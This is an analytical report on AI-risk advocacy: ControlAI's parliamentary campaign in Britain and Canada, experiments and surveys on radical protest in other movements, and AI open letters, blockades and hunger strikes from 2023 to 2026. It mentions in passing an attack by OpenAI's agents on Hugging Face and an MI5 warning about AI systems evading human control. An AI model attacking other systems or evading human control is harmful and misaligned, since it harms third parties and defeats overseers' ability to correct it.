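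ControlAI's rate also depends on the starting date. The post counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings and requests to sign to September. Counting from September makes the period 20 months and lowers the rate to about 6.3 a month, below that of the People's Pledge.

Signing was also easier in some campaigns than in others. Supporters of the Big Ask signed an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that commits an MP to very little. The People's Pledge had a popular cause and support from Boris Johnson within ten days. ControlAI's supporters signed a statement about extinction when hardly any legislators anywhere had done so. Their signatures were probably harder to win than those for the other two campaigns, but there is no way to say how many early day motion signatures each one is equivalent to.

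Even legislators who sign the same statement can mean different things by it. Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities as well as formal recognition of the threat from superintelligence. The two goals are compatible, but a campaigner who counts her signature only as a vote for slowing AI down would overlook the investment she wants.

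The post discloses a conflict of interest. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded and which collaborates with ControlAI. They took many of their figures from ControlAI and let it comment on a draft. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and others can redo the sums because the figures are published. But the conflict is a reason to be careful with the post's conclusion that funding ControlAI is probably among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. To support that conclusion, the authors would need to show that signatures lead to laws and that those laws make extinction less likely.

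The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. A climate bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the campaign began. The campaign relied on about 200,000 people writing to their MPs and on a coalition of more than 100 organisations, so its success came partly from public pressure. But climate change was already widely accepted as a problem, and the comparison includes only well-known campaigns that did fairly well. Mass letter-writing might look less effective if the comparison also included forgotten campaigns.

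### Industry's access to ministers

Most of ControlAI's signatories are backbenchers, who can speak and propose amendments but rarely get a law passed if the government objects. Industry concentrates on the people who run the government. According to lgonza's post, official disclosures show that ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with industry or its supporters between October 2024 and December 2025, while ControlAI had about one.

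The science and technology department held 314 of those meetings, about five a week. Industry participants there outnumbered others by 8.7 to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for all non-industry participants. The true imbalance could be larger or smaller, since the disclosures don't cover meetings with ministers' advisers or informal contacts.

The post acknowledges that it compares industry's meetings with ministers to ControlAI's meetings with backbenchers. Ministers also have good reasons to meet companies that want to build data centres or sell software to hospitals, and many of the 530 meetings may have had nothing to do with safety. The figures are still a reason not to judge ControlAI's influence by how many MPs it has met, because a minister who hears about growth from companies every day may discount a letter from 70 parliamentarians.

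### What happened in Parliament

The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, and ControlAI says its work led to both. On 8 January Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). In his question to the government, he cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about AI systems that may evade human control. That warning may have done as much as any campaign to convince peers that the subject was respectable.

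The link is clearer for the debate of 29 January on an international moratorium. Lord Hunt, the Labour peer who opened it, thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Thursday 29th January 2026*). Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, also thanked the group and said a second debate within a month was a sign of growing concern. The government was not persuaded, and a minister replied that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a world leader in developing and using AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*).

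In March, Sobel and other MPs proposed New Clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* confirms that the group worked with Sobel on it. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would also have had to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI".

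NC12 came before the House of Commons on 16 June with more than a dozen other proposed clauses. MPs voted on three amendments to the bill and rejected all of them, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. They then passed the bill without voting on NC12. The closest vote was 162 to 246, so NC12's 11 sponsors would have needed support from many more MPs to defeat the government.

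Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar shutdown powers when the bill reached the Lords, ITPro reported. On 19 October the government proposed its own AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) writes, apparently about the same clause, that it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

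There is no documented link between this and NC12, though it resembles a milder form of it. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face came between the two, and after that summer a government might well have wanted to investigate AI incidents even if it had never heard of ControlAI.

Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that on 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan's (2026) *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

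This is better evidence of commitment than the original statement because a ban is much harder to ask for. By May, 93 members of the two houses had signed the statement. If most of the letter's signatories came from that group, roughly three-quarters of ControlAI's supporters at Westminster were willing to go from backing regulation to backing a ban within a few months. We can't tell how many did without comparing the two lists.

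The government declined to support the bill. It was due for its second reading on 13 November, but backbenchers' bills rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time.

### Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans should always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He said he would put AI at the top of the G20's agenda and seek a "Manchester Compact" on safety. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair.

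Much of this resembles what ControlAI's supporters had asked for in September, especially the use of the G20. lgonza's post says ControlAI had also briefed the Prime Minister's office, though before Burnham took over. A supporter could reasonably suspect that ControlAI had some influence.

According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham based his warning on conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI companies. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. The announcement doesn't mention ControlAI, Sobel's bill or the parliamentarians' letter. The announcement also followed a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham suspected AI tools had made possible.

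Politicians don't usually credit campaigners for their ideas, so Burnham's failure to mention ControlAI proves little. In his speech, he called for human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, but he did not propose banning superintelligence. If ControlAI influenced him, it was more successful in getting him to talk about the danger than in winning his support for a ban.

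The conversations with Amodei and Hassabis also suggest that industry and advocates sometimes give politicians the same warning. Both men have said publicly that AI could be dangerous, and their conversations seem to have contributed to a prime minister's alarm. Industry's much greater access to ministers may therefore sometimes help spread that warning, even if companies then argue against strict rules.

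ControlAI's role is best documented where a few sympathetic parliamentarians could act alone, by opening a debate or introducing a bill. No document connects it to anything the government has adopted. The campaign may have had no effect on ministers, or ministers may have become more worried because their own MPs kept raising the subject. Signatures and speeches can't show which happened, but internal government papers or interviews with officials might.

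### Hearings in Canada

ControlAI has tried to repeat its British campaign elsewhere. In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in around nine months. Andrea Miotti says this work led to parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included Max Tegmark, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and two people from ControlAI, one of them Miotti.

The claim that ControlAI caused the hearings comes from ControlAI itself, and AI was becoming more prominent everywhere in that period. The witness list makes the claim plausible, because committees don't often call two people from a small foreign campaign group by chance. If the claim is right, one person achieved in nine months what took about three people more than a year in Britain, though the second country may have been easier because ControlAI could point to Britain.

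A hearing is also a better setting for a stark message than most, because legislators can question the witnesses and invite others who disagree. But it doesn't commit anyone to anything. ControlAI has since begun a Canadian campaign to prohibit superintelligence, which is a much bigger request than a hearing.

### Public attention and party politics

Advocates can also try to reach legislators through the public. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Daniel Schiff compared about five million Twitter posts about AI by the public with posts by members of the US Congress between 2017 and early 2021. When the public posted more about AI, members of Congress tended to post more about it afterwards, but only when the public discussed AI's economic side rather than its ethical side.

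The order of events is weaker evidence than random assignment. Ordinary users and congressional offices may have been reacting to the same news, with users posting within minutes and offices taking a few days. Posting is also a form of attention that takes a politician very little effort. Still, the result fits the message tests in which jobs did better than extinction, and it suggests that a public campaign about jobs might get legislators talking about AI sooner than one about ethics. Schiff and Schiff found no such difference between framings in their private emails to legislators. Legislators may be equally curious about both subjects but prefer to talk in public about the one that affects voters' incomes.

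Party seems to matter little in private meetings. García Martínez, who had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react very differently, found that a politician's background in computer science or a child working in technology affected a meeting more than party did. The letter to Burnham had signatories from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party.

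However, emails and private meetings don't test party loyalty much. A Labour MP who signed ControlAI's first statement was asking a Labour government to keep its promise, but one who votes for Sobel's bill would be defying that government. Agreement across parties may therefore look strongest while the request is mild, and weaken once party leaders take opposing positions.

Advocates have a practical reason to protect that agreement. The Conservative Environment Network, another campaign in lgonza's comparison, spent about 15 years building a group of more than 130 Conservative MPs who supported environmental principles. After the party lost the 2024 election, 49 were left.

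## Protest in other movements: experiments and surveys

Advocates on both sides of the debate over AI protests mostly cite research on other causes, because there is almost none on AI protests. In late 2025 Sam Nadel, director of Social Change Lab, sought about $53,000 to find out which AI harms would get people to sign a petition or join a campaign. Nadel wrote in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* that "virtually no empirical research" existed on mobilising people around AI governance.

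The closest study since then is a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI and said how willing they were to act. Extinction came last, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. But the trial tested messages rather than protests, and no controlled study of an AI march, blockade or hunger strike seems to have appeared by December 2026. Advocates therefore have to draw on campaigns about climate, animals, civil rights and genetically modified crops.

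### The activist's dilemma

Protesters once blocked the path of the social psychologist Matthew Feinberg at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he supported their cause but found it hard to sympathise with them afterwards, and he began to wonder how such protests affect a movement.

*The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which 3,399 people read about protests on subjects such as animal rights, abortion and Donald Trump. Some of the protests were more extreme than others. An action counted as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, so a peaceful road block could qualify.

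The more extreme actions reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. People tended to judge the extreme actions immoral, feel less emotionally connected to the protesters and identify less with them.

Even sympathisers became less supportive of protesters who used extreme tactics. *The Activist's Dilemma*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports that support fell among conservatives for anti-abortion protesters who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and among liberals for protesters who stopped Trump supporters from driving to a rally. Feinberg told Dolan (2020), in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*, that extreme anti-Trump protests made people more willing to support Trump.

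Activists don't seem to expect this. Feinberg and his co-authors also surveyed 121 of them, and all but seven were at least "somewhat willing" to take extreme action. They generally thought it would increase public support.

Activists face a dilemma because extreme actions also attract attention and put pressure on institutions. The experiments can't measure that benefit because everyone in them reads about a protest, whereas most people never hear about a quiet march. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, makes this objection and argues that a radical protest may have a smaller effect on each viewer but reach far more viewers. This argument works only if the effect on each viewer is still positive, since wider reach also increases backlash. Attention could still help by making the issue more salient, as it did among the Britons who read news articles about disruptive protests.

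Another difficulty is choosing what to compare an extreme protest with. Faunalytics' *The Challenges Of Researching Animal Advocacy Protests* discusses an experiment in which peaceful rallies against animal testing won more support than break-ins at laboratories. Every participant read about a protest, so the break-ins may have reduced support or just increased it less than the rallies did.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment with 8,001 people in France. Some were in a control group, and the rest read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with the control group, people who read about extreme actions were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These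 drops were larger for more extreme actions. With so many participants, though, even a very small drop could be statistically significant.

In a German experiment, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025, *Worth the Risk?*) isolated the effect of blocking a road. They varied a news report about climate protesters at the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the protesters stood in a park beside the building, and in another they blocked the street next to it. Among 1,698 readers, average approval of the protest was 8.0 on an 11-point scale for the park and 5.9 for the street. Support for the protesters' demands hardly differed.

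The sample was more male and left-leaning than the German public, but people on the right showed the same pattern. A bigger problem is that Germans had already seen months of coverage of activists gluing themselves to roads, so one more story may have added little to what they already believed about climate activists. Even among those who read about the protest in the park, 23% later said that the protesters had blocked the street.

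### Radical tactics and radical demands

Willer and Feinberg also studied how radicals affect the moderates in their own movement. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) had each participant read about two groups. The first group used either radical or moderate tactics and made either radical or moderate demands, giving four versions. The second was a moderate group, described the same way to everyone.

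About 1,100 people read about animal rights groups in one experiment, and about 1,650 read about climate groups in another. In the climate experiment, the first climate group either held marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. It demanded either that fossil fuels be phased out of cars and buildings over 15 years or that all use of fossil fuels end within one year.

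Average support for the moderate climate group was 73.2 when the first group used radical tactics and 69.3 when it did not. People were also more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions (53.1 compared with 48.9). In both the climate and animal rights experiments, support for the moderate group was higher by about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The radical tactics seem to have made the moderates look less radical by comparison.

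In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by about half a standard deviation, over three times the moderates' gain. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if the moderates are the ones who negotiate with governments, but not if the radicals need recruits.

Radical demands did not significantly change support for the moderates in either experiment, but they reduced support for the group that made them even more than radical tactics did. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group averaged 2.99 when its tactics were radical and 3.94 when they were moderate. It averaged 2.53 when the group's demand was radical and 4.46 when it was moderate. The radical demand was to end all human use of animal products, which would change most readers' lives far more than a halt to AI development would. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that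 a group can make other AI campaigners look moderate just by demanding a halt at lawful marches.

Simpson and colleagues warn that their design may favour a positive radical flank effect. People read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes the contrast obvious. Outside an experiment, they might hear from a moderate group months after seeing a blockade, when they may only remember that "those climate people" block roads. Opponents can also deliberately link the two groups.

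The French experiment found no such benefit for moderates. If its five groups were equal in size, each had about 1,600 people, enough for a very good chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in a British experiment about a university's catering, but it only reduced support for the radicals in an American experiment about fracking.

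Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 Britons. Blockades and spray paint turned people against the activists but showed no sign of harming the wider movement or its cause.

| Experiments | People | Support for radicals or their protest | Support for the cause | Support for moderates |
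|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, several movements | 3,399 | Fell | Fell in five of six | – |
| US, animals and climate | 2,772 | Fell | No change found | Rose slightly |
| France, climate | 8,001 | Fell | Fell | No rise found |
| Germany, climate | 1,698 | Fell | No change found | No change found |
| Australia and Britain, climate | 689 | Fell | No change found | – |

A dash means there is no separate result for moderate groups. People consistently disapprove of radical protests, but the experiments give conflicting results on whether this damages the cause. The French result deserves a lot of weight because the experiment was large and had a control group that did not read about any protest.

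### Just Stop Oil

Surveys around real protests avoid some of these problems because people hear about the protests in the usual ways. The British group Just Stop Oil wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. In April 2022 it blockaded oil depots while Extinction Rebellion held its own protests. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK* reports three surveys of about 2,000 people each, taken before, during and after most of these protests. 18% supported Just Stop Oil's protests and 56% opposed them, but support for its goals barely changed, moving from 4.61 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale.

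Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway from 7 to 11 November 2022 by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab commissioned surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) is the peer-reviewed version of the study.

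Because the same people answered twice, the rise can't be due to a different mix of respondents. But without a control group, we can't separate the blockade's effect from the effects of other events in those two weeks. The COP27 climate summit ran from 6 to 18 November, and Social Change Lab thinks it was probably the main reason support for climate policies rose by 0.21 points. The summit could also have hidden a backlash. If it raised support by 0.30 points and the blockade lowered it by 0.09, the surveys would show the same rise. The surveys still make a large, immediate backlash unlikely, since the summit would have had to cancel it out.

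Social Change Lab argues that the summit can't explain the link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth, because awareness wasn't linked to support for climate policies. That is some evidence for a radical flank effect. But people who followed the news more closely that fortnight may simply have learned more about both groups. Asking about the two groups together may also have created the contrast the survey was meant to detect. The forum post *Protest movements* argues that social desirability and similar biases could account for all the effects in surveys like these.

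Even if the link between awareness and support is causal, it seems too weak to explain the whole rise in support. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would explain only about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in support.

There were also signs of polarisation. As people became more aware of Just Stop Oil, those who already identified with Friends of the Earth tended to become more supportive of climate policies, while others tended to become less supportive. This difference could be due to chance. But *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, a 2026 study of 225,121 comments on German news sites, found a similar pattern. More coverage of radical protests was followed by more support for a moderate group in comments on left-leaning sites and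 less on right-leaning ones. Neither effect appeared over longer periods.

The effects of protest may fade in other movements too. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive animal rights protests can make people less sympathetic to animals at first, but it cites later research suggesting that this drop in sympathy doesn't last.

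*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examines all three years of the campaign. The campaign got an extraordinary amount of attention for its size. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a London march at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest, but got less press coverage that month than Just Stop Oil.

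Much of the attention Just Stop Oil received went to the protesters instead of their demand. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 *Guardian* articles that mentioned the group stated its demand clearly, but in June 2023 only 2 of 34 did. The *Daily Mail* called the activists "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles on them. When Berglund and colleagues surveyed 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Many of the others thought it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels at once.

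Concern about climate change stayed high throughout. Support for a ban on new licences fell in mid-2023, mostly among Conservative voters, but had recovered by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues attribute the fall to the Conservative government, which was defending new licences and called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Their explanation is plausible, but Just Stop Oil had given the government a convenient opponent.

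Labour won the 2024 election and banned new oil and gas licences, and in March 2025 Just Stop Oil declared victory and ended its disruptive protests. Labour might well have banned the licences without the campaign. The campaign probably helped to make licences a political issue, since press coverage of them often rose shortly after coverage of the group did. It also gave ministers a justification for harsher protest laws, and judges sent five of the group's members to prison for four to five years.

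### Protest and votes in the 1960s

Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protests in the US between 1960 and 1972 measured votes rather than survey answers. Wasow found that nonviolent protests, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters, led newspapers and members of Congress to talk more about civil rights. In counties near such protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. When protesters started the violence, their attention moved to crime and riots.

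It is hard to tell whether riots change votes, because places that have riots differ from places that don't. Wasow used rainfall to address this problem. After Martin Luther King was murdered in April 1968, riots broke out in more than 100 cities, but they were less likely where it rained. Since the weather that month had nothing to do with local politics, Wasow could compare wet and dry counties almost as if the riots had been assigned at random. He estimated that the riots moved white voters 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points towards the Republicans in November, probably enough to decide a close election.

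The wide range means the estimate is very uncertain. Rain also falls on whole regions at once, so the hundreds of counties provide far fewer independent comparisons than their number suggests. A wet region might have voted differently anyway, particularly in 1968, when the segregationist George Wallace won five Southern states. The result for nonviolent protests comes from comparing similar counties, so it is more vulnerable to differences that Wasow couldn't measure.

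*Do Protests Work?* reviews several studies, including one that compared Tea Party rallies in 2009 on wet and dry days and found that larger rallies won Republicans more votes. The evidence suggests that nonviolent protests can win votes in the US, but researchers tend to study famous movements. The Living Library's *Social movements and public opinion in the United States* summarises a broader study of 14 movements between 2017 and 2022. These protests produced a lot of internet activity, but only the Black Lives Matter protests after the murder of George Floyd had a detectable effect on opinions or votes.

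The civil rights movement is also the original example of a radical flank effect. The sociologist Herbert Haines studied donations to seven civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970 and found that white donors gave more to moderate groups as other groups became more radical. Waging Nonviolence (2022) cites the study as evidence that radicals help moderates. But the same period included televised police violence and new civil rights laws, either of which could have led people to donate.

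In a third version of Joly and colleagues' story, a driver attacked the activists blocking the street in Berlin. Approval of the protest was 5.6, no higher than the 5.9 without the attack. Advocates sometimes hope that a harsh response to protesters will win sympathy, as it did in the 1960s, when police attacked people who were asking for the right to vote. But many readers of the Berlin story may have felt some sympathy for the driver, who was stuck in traffic.

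### Genetically modified crops

Europe's campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops is one of the better precedents for AI, because it led governments to restrict a profitable technology before anyone had shown that it caused serious harm. Activists began questioning the technology in the 1980s, when few people had heard of it and Europe had hardly any rules on it.

Opposition to GM food rose quickly between 1996 and 1999, from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products, starting with the British chain Iceland in March 1998. In June 1999 five countries said they would block new approvals, and the EU approved no new GM crops for several years. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on about 100,000 hectares, compared with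 more than 70 million in the US.

Protesters played a visible part in this. Small groups got a lot of press coverage with stunts such as dressing up as superheroes and occupying offices of the seed company Monsanto. Others destroyed experimental crops, which made research more expensive. Security for one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, although bans and falling demand would also have discouraged companies from running them.

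Circumstances and allies also helped the protests a great deal. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The disease destroyed trust in food regulators just as the first GM crops were arriving, though it had nothing to do with genetic modification. The cloning of Dolly the sheep became news in February 1997. GM food was at best slightly cheaper, so shoppers gave up little by refusing it. Green parties were in government in several countries, and farmers, consumer groups and churches joined the campaign.

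European institutions mattered too. National governments could ban a crop at home, and a few of them could block approval for the whole EU. American activists had fewer such opportunities. Protest could still have been important, since mad cow disease alone wouldn't have made people worry about soya. But a campaign with the same tactics and none of these advantages might have achieved very little.

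Scientific reviews have since found no evidence that approved GM crops are riskier to eat than conventional ones. The campaign illustrates Alexander's point about symmetric weapons, because its tactics worked even though one of its main claims was apparently wrong.

### From other causes to AI

Most Britons already cared about climate change before Just Stop Oil existed. In a survey by Berglund and colleagues, 82% called it an important issue, so the protests could do little to increase concern, and people with settled views were unlikely to change them because a protest blocked traffic. Many people know much less about the danger from advanced AI. A protest could therefore teach them more, but it could also do more damage if, as Ruthenis fears, it is the first thing they hear about the subject. The studies that found no harm to the climate cause are weak evidence that an AI blockade would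 not harm AI risk advocacy.

Social Change Lab suggests that a positive radical flank effect may work best in large movements with clearly distinct wings. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades, whereas few people could name a moderate AI safety group.

Visible harm helps campaigners. Television viewers in the 1960s could see police beating marchers, but AI risk campaigners can't show people extinction before it happens. They may do better after an event such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, though the GM case suggests that the event needn't involve the technology they oppose.

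Such events can get too much credit, however. Waging Nonviolence (2025) says that activists rallied around the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams and forced cities like San Francisco to ban facial recognition, but San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before police arrested Williams in January 2020.

Berglund and colleagues cite research on American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements, which found that protest rarely changed policy without favourable public opinion and political allies. Public opinion favours AI safety standards. Support for a halt is less certain, because it depends heavily on the alternative that pollsters offer. The GM campaigners' situation may therefore be closer to that of protesters who demand mandatory testing than to that of protesters who demand a ban on superintelligence.

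Companies give in most easily when the demand costs them little. A supermarket could drop GM ingredients and sell the same biscuits, and a food company can buy eggs from cage-free hens, but a company that stopped trying to build more powerful AI would be giving up its main business. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* counts cage-free campaigns among the successes in which protest seems to have helped, but adds that the effect of demonstrations is hard to separate from that of the rest of the campaign.

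AI companies have made smaller concessions. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Google needed these employees and could drop one contract without changing its plans. Outsiders who ask for a specific safety measure may have some chance of similar success, especially if employees support them.

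Governments can impose a halt that no company would choose, but the GM precedent is less encouraging for AI than it looks. France could keep GM crops out of its own fields whatever American farmers grew, but if it alone banned superintelligence, people there would still be in danger from a system built in California.

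## The record of public AI campaigns from 2023 to 2026

None of the public AI campaigns from 2023 to 2026 had a control group, so we can only compare what each one asked for with what happened next, and look for signs that the people who acted had considered the campaign.

### Letters and statements in 2023

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and eventually more than 30,000 others signed. No leading lab paused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company wasn't yet training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter and didn't say that OpenAI was responding to it.

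Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, objected that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and neglected people AI companies were already harming. Six months later Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the Guardian that he had never expected the companies to stop. He had wanted to make it acceptable to voice worries that people were keeping to themselves. The letter may well have done that, but this goal was easier to meet than the one stated in its text, and nobody measured whether it was met.

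The letter reached European politicians. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament wrote their own open letter. They found parts of the original alarmist but agreed that AI needed urgent political attention, and they asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen to convene a summit. Few AI campaigns have such a clear link to a political response. But most of the twelve were already working on the EU's AI Act, so the original letter didn't introduce them to the subject.

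Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought six months was far too little. In TIME magazine he called instead for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The next day a reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed. The article had got the press corps' attention, but the laughter suggests it hadn't convinced them. Critics accused him of calling for violence. He answered that he meant governments enforcing a treaty, as they enforce other treaties, and not attacks by individuals.

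In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Some critics suspected them of advertising how powerful their products were, or of inviting rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Those motives might explain why the executives signed, but not why Geoffrey Hinton did, since he had just left Google to speak freely. Other critics repeated the complaint that such warnings neglect present harms. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments later supported his view as it applies to public concern.

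Von der Leyen quoted the sentence in her annual speech to the European Parliament that September. The statement's effect in Britain is less clear. Rishi Sunak announced a summit on AI safety a week after the statement appeared, but he had met the heads of the same three companies six days before it came out, and the official account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats.

Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, after seven months of public warnings. Transformer credits the order to insider advocacy. Biden's deputy chief of staff gave the Associated Press another explanation, that the president had become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI as the villain.

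### The book and the call for a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares argued for an international ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. Many people were curious enough to buy it, but people who buy a book with that title are not a random sample of the public.

Some reviewers rejected the argument outright. The philosopher William MacAskill takes the risk seriously but thought the book far too confident. The book compares AI training to evolution, which shaped humans to spread their genes but produced a species that uses contraception. MacAskill objected that developers, unlike evolution, can test an AI system and correct it many times, and that the book relies on a sudden jump in capability. The book answers that all those corrections happen while the system is too weak to take over. Nobody can safely test whether they still hold once it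 is strong enough. How much this matters depends on how much the stronger system differs from the last one developers could test, so the underlying disagreement is about whether capability will jump suddenly.

A month later the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy, and that any body strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban would itself be dangerous. In a debate with Ball, Tegmark compared the proposal to drug regulation, in which companies must show that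 a product is safe before they sell it. The comparison addresses the vagueness objection better than the enforcement one, because a drug regulator controls sales in one country, and a superintelligence could be dangerous before anyone sold it.

| Campaign | Request | Did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training stronger systems for six months | No |
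| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | Yes, all three |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe | No |

The statement that all three signed had the starkest warning but the mildest request. Executives are apparently willing to say that their technology could kill everyone if they can keep building it.

### Blockades and the lockdown at OpenAI

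Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AI that outperforms humans, and its members have repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. They hoped to tell a jury that the danger from AI justified breaking the law. In November 2025 an investigator working on their defence walked onto a stage in San Francisco and handed a subpoena to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which got the case into the news. No company or government seems to have changed a policy in response to the blockades.

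Later that month OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat. Transformer reported that the person who had purportedly made it was said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned all violence, and PauseAI did so again in 2026 after the attack linked to Moreno-Gama. PauseAI also forbids its members to break the law, while Stop AI accepts arrests as part of its method.

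The public may not notice that difference. Nobody appears to have polled people before and after either episode, so we don't know whether the groups or moderate organisations lost support. Tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI's British campaign in September 2026, so the lockdown evidently didn't stop people from associating with the group.

### The hunger strikes of 2025

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic and delivered a letter asking its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing the most advanced AI, but Amodei did not stop. Reichstadter's example led Michaël Trazzi to fast outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi had been to a small one-day PauseAI protest and told Transformer that this was no way to pressure a company. He said protesters do that by being annoying and "by getting some immediate attention,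 by coming every day".

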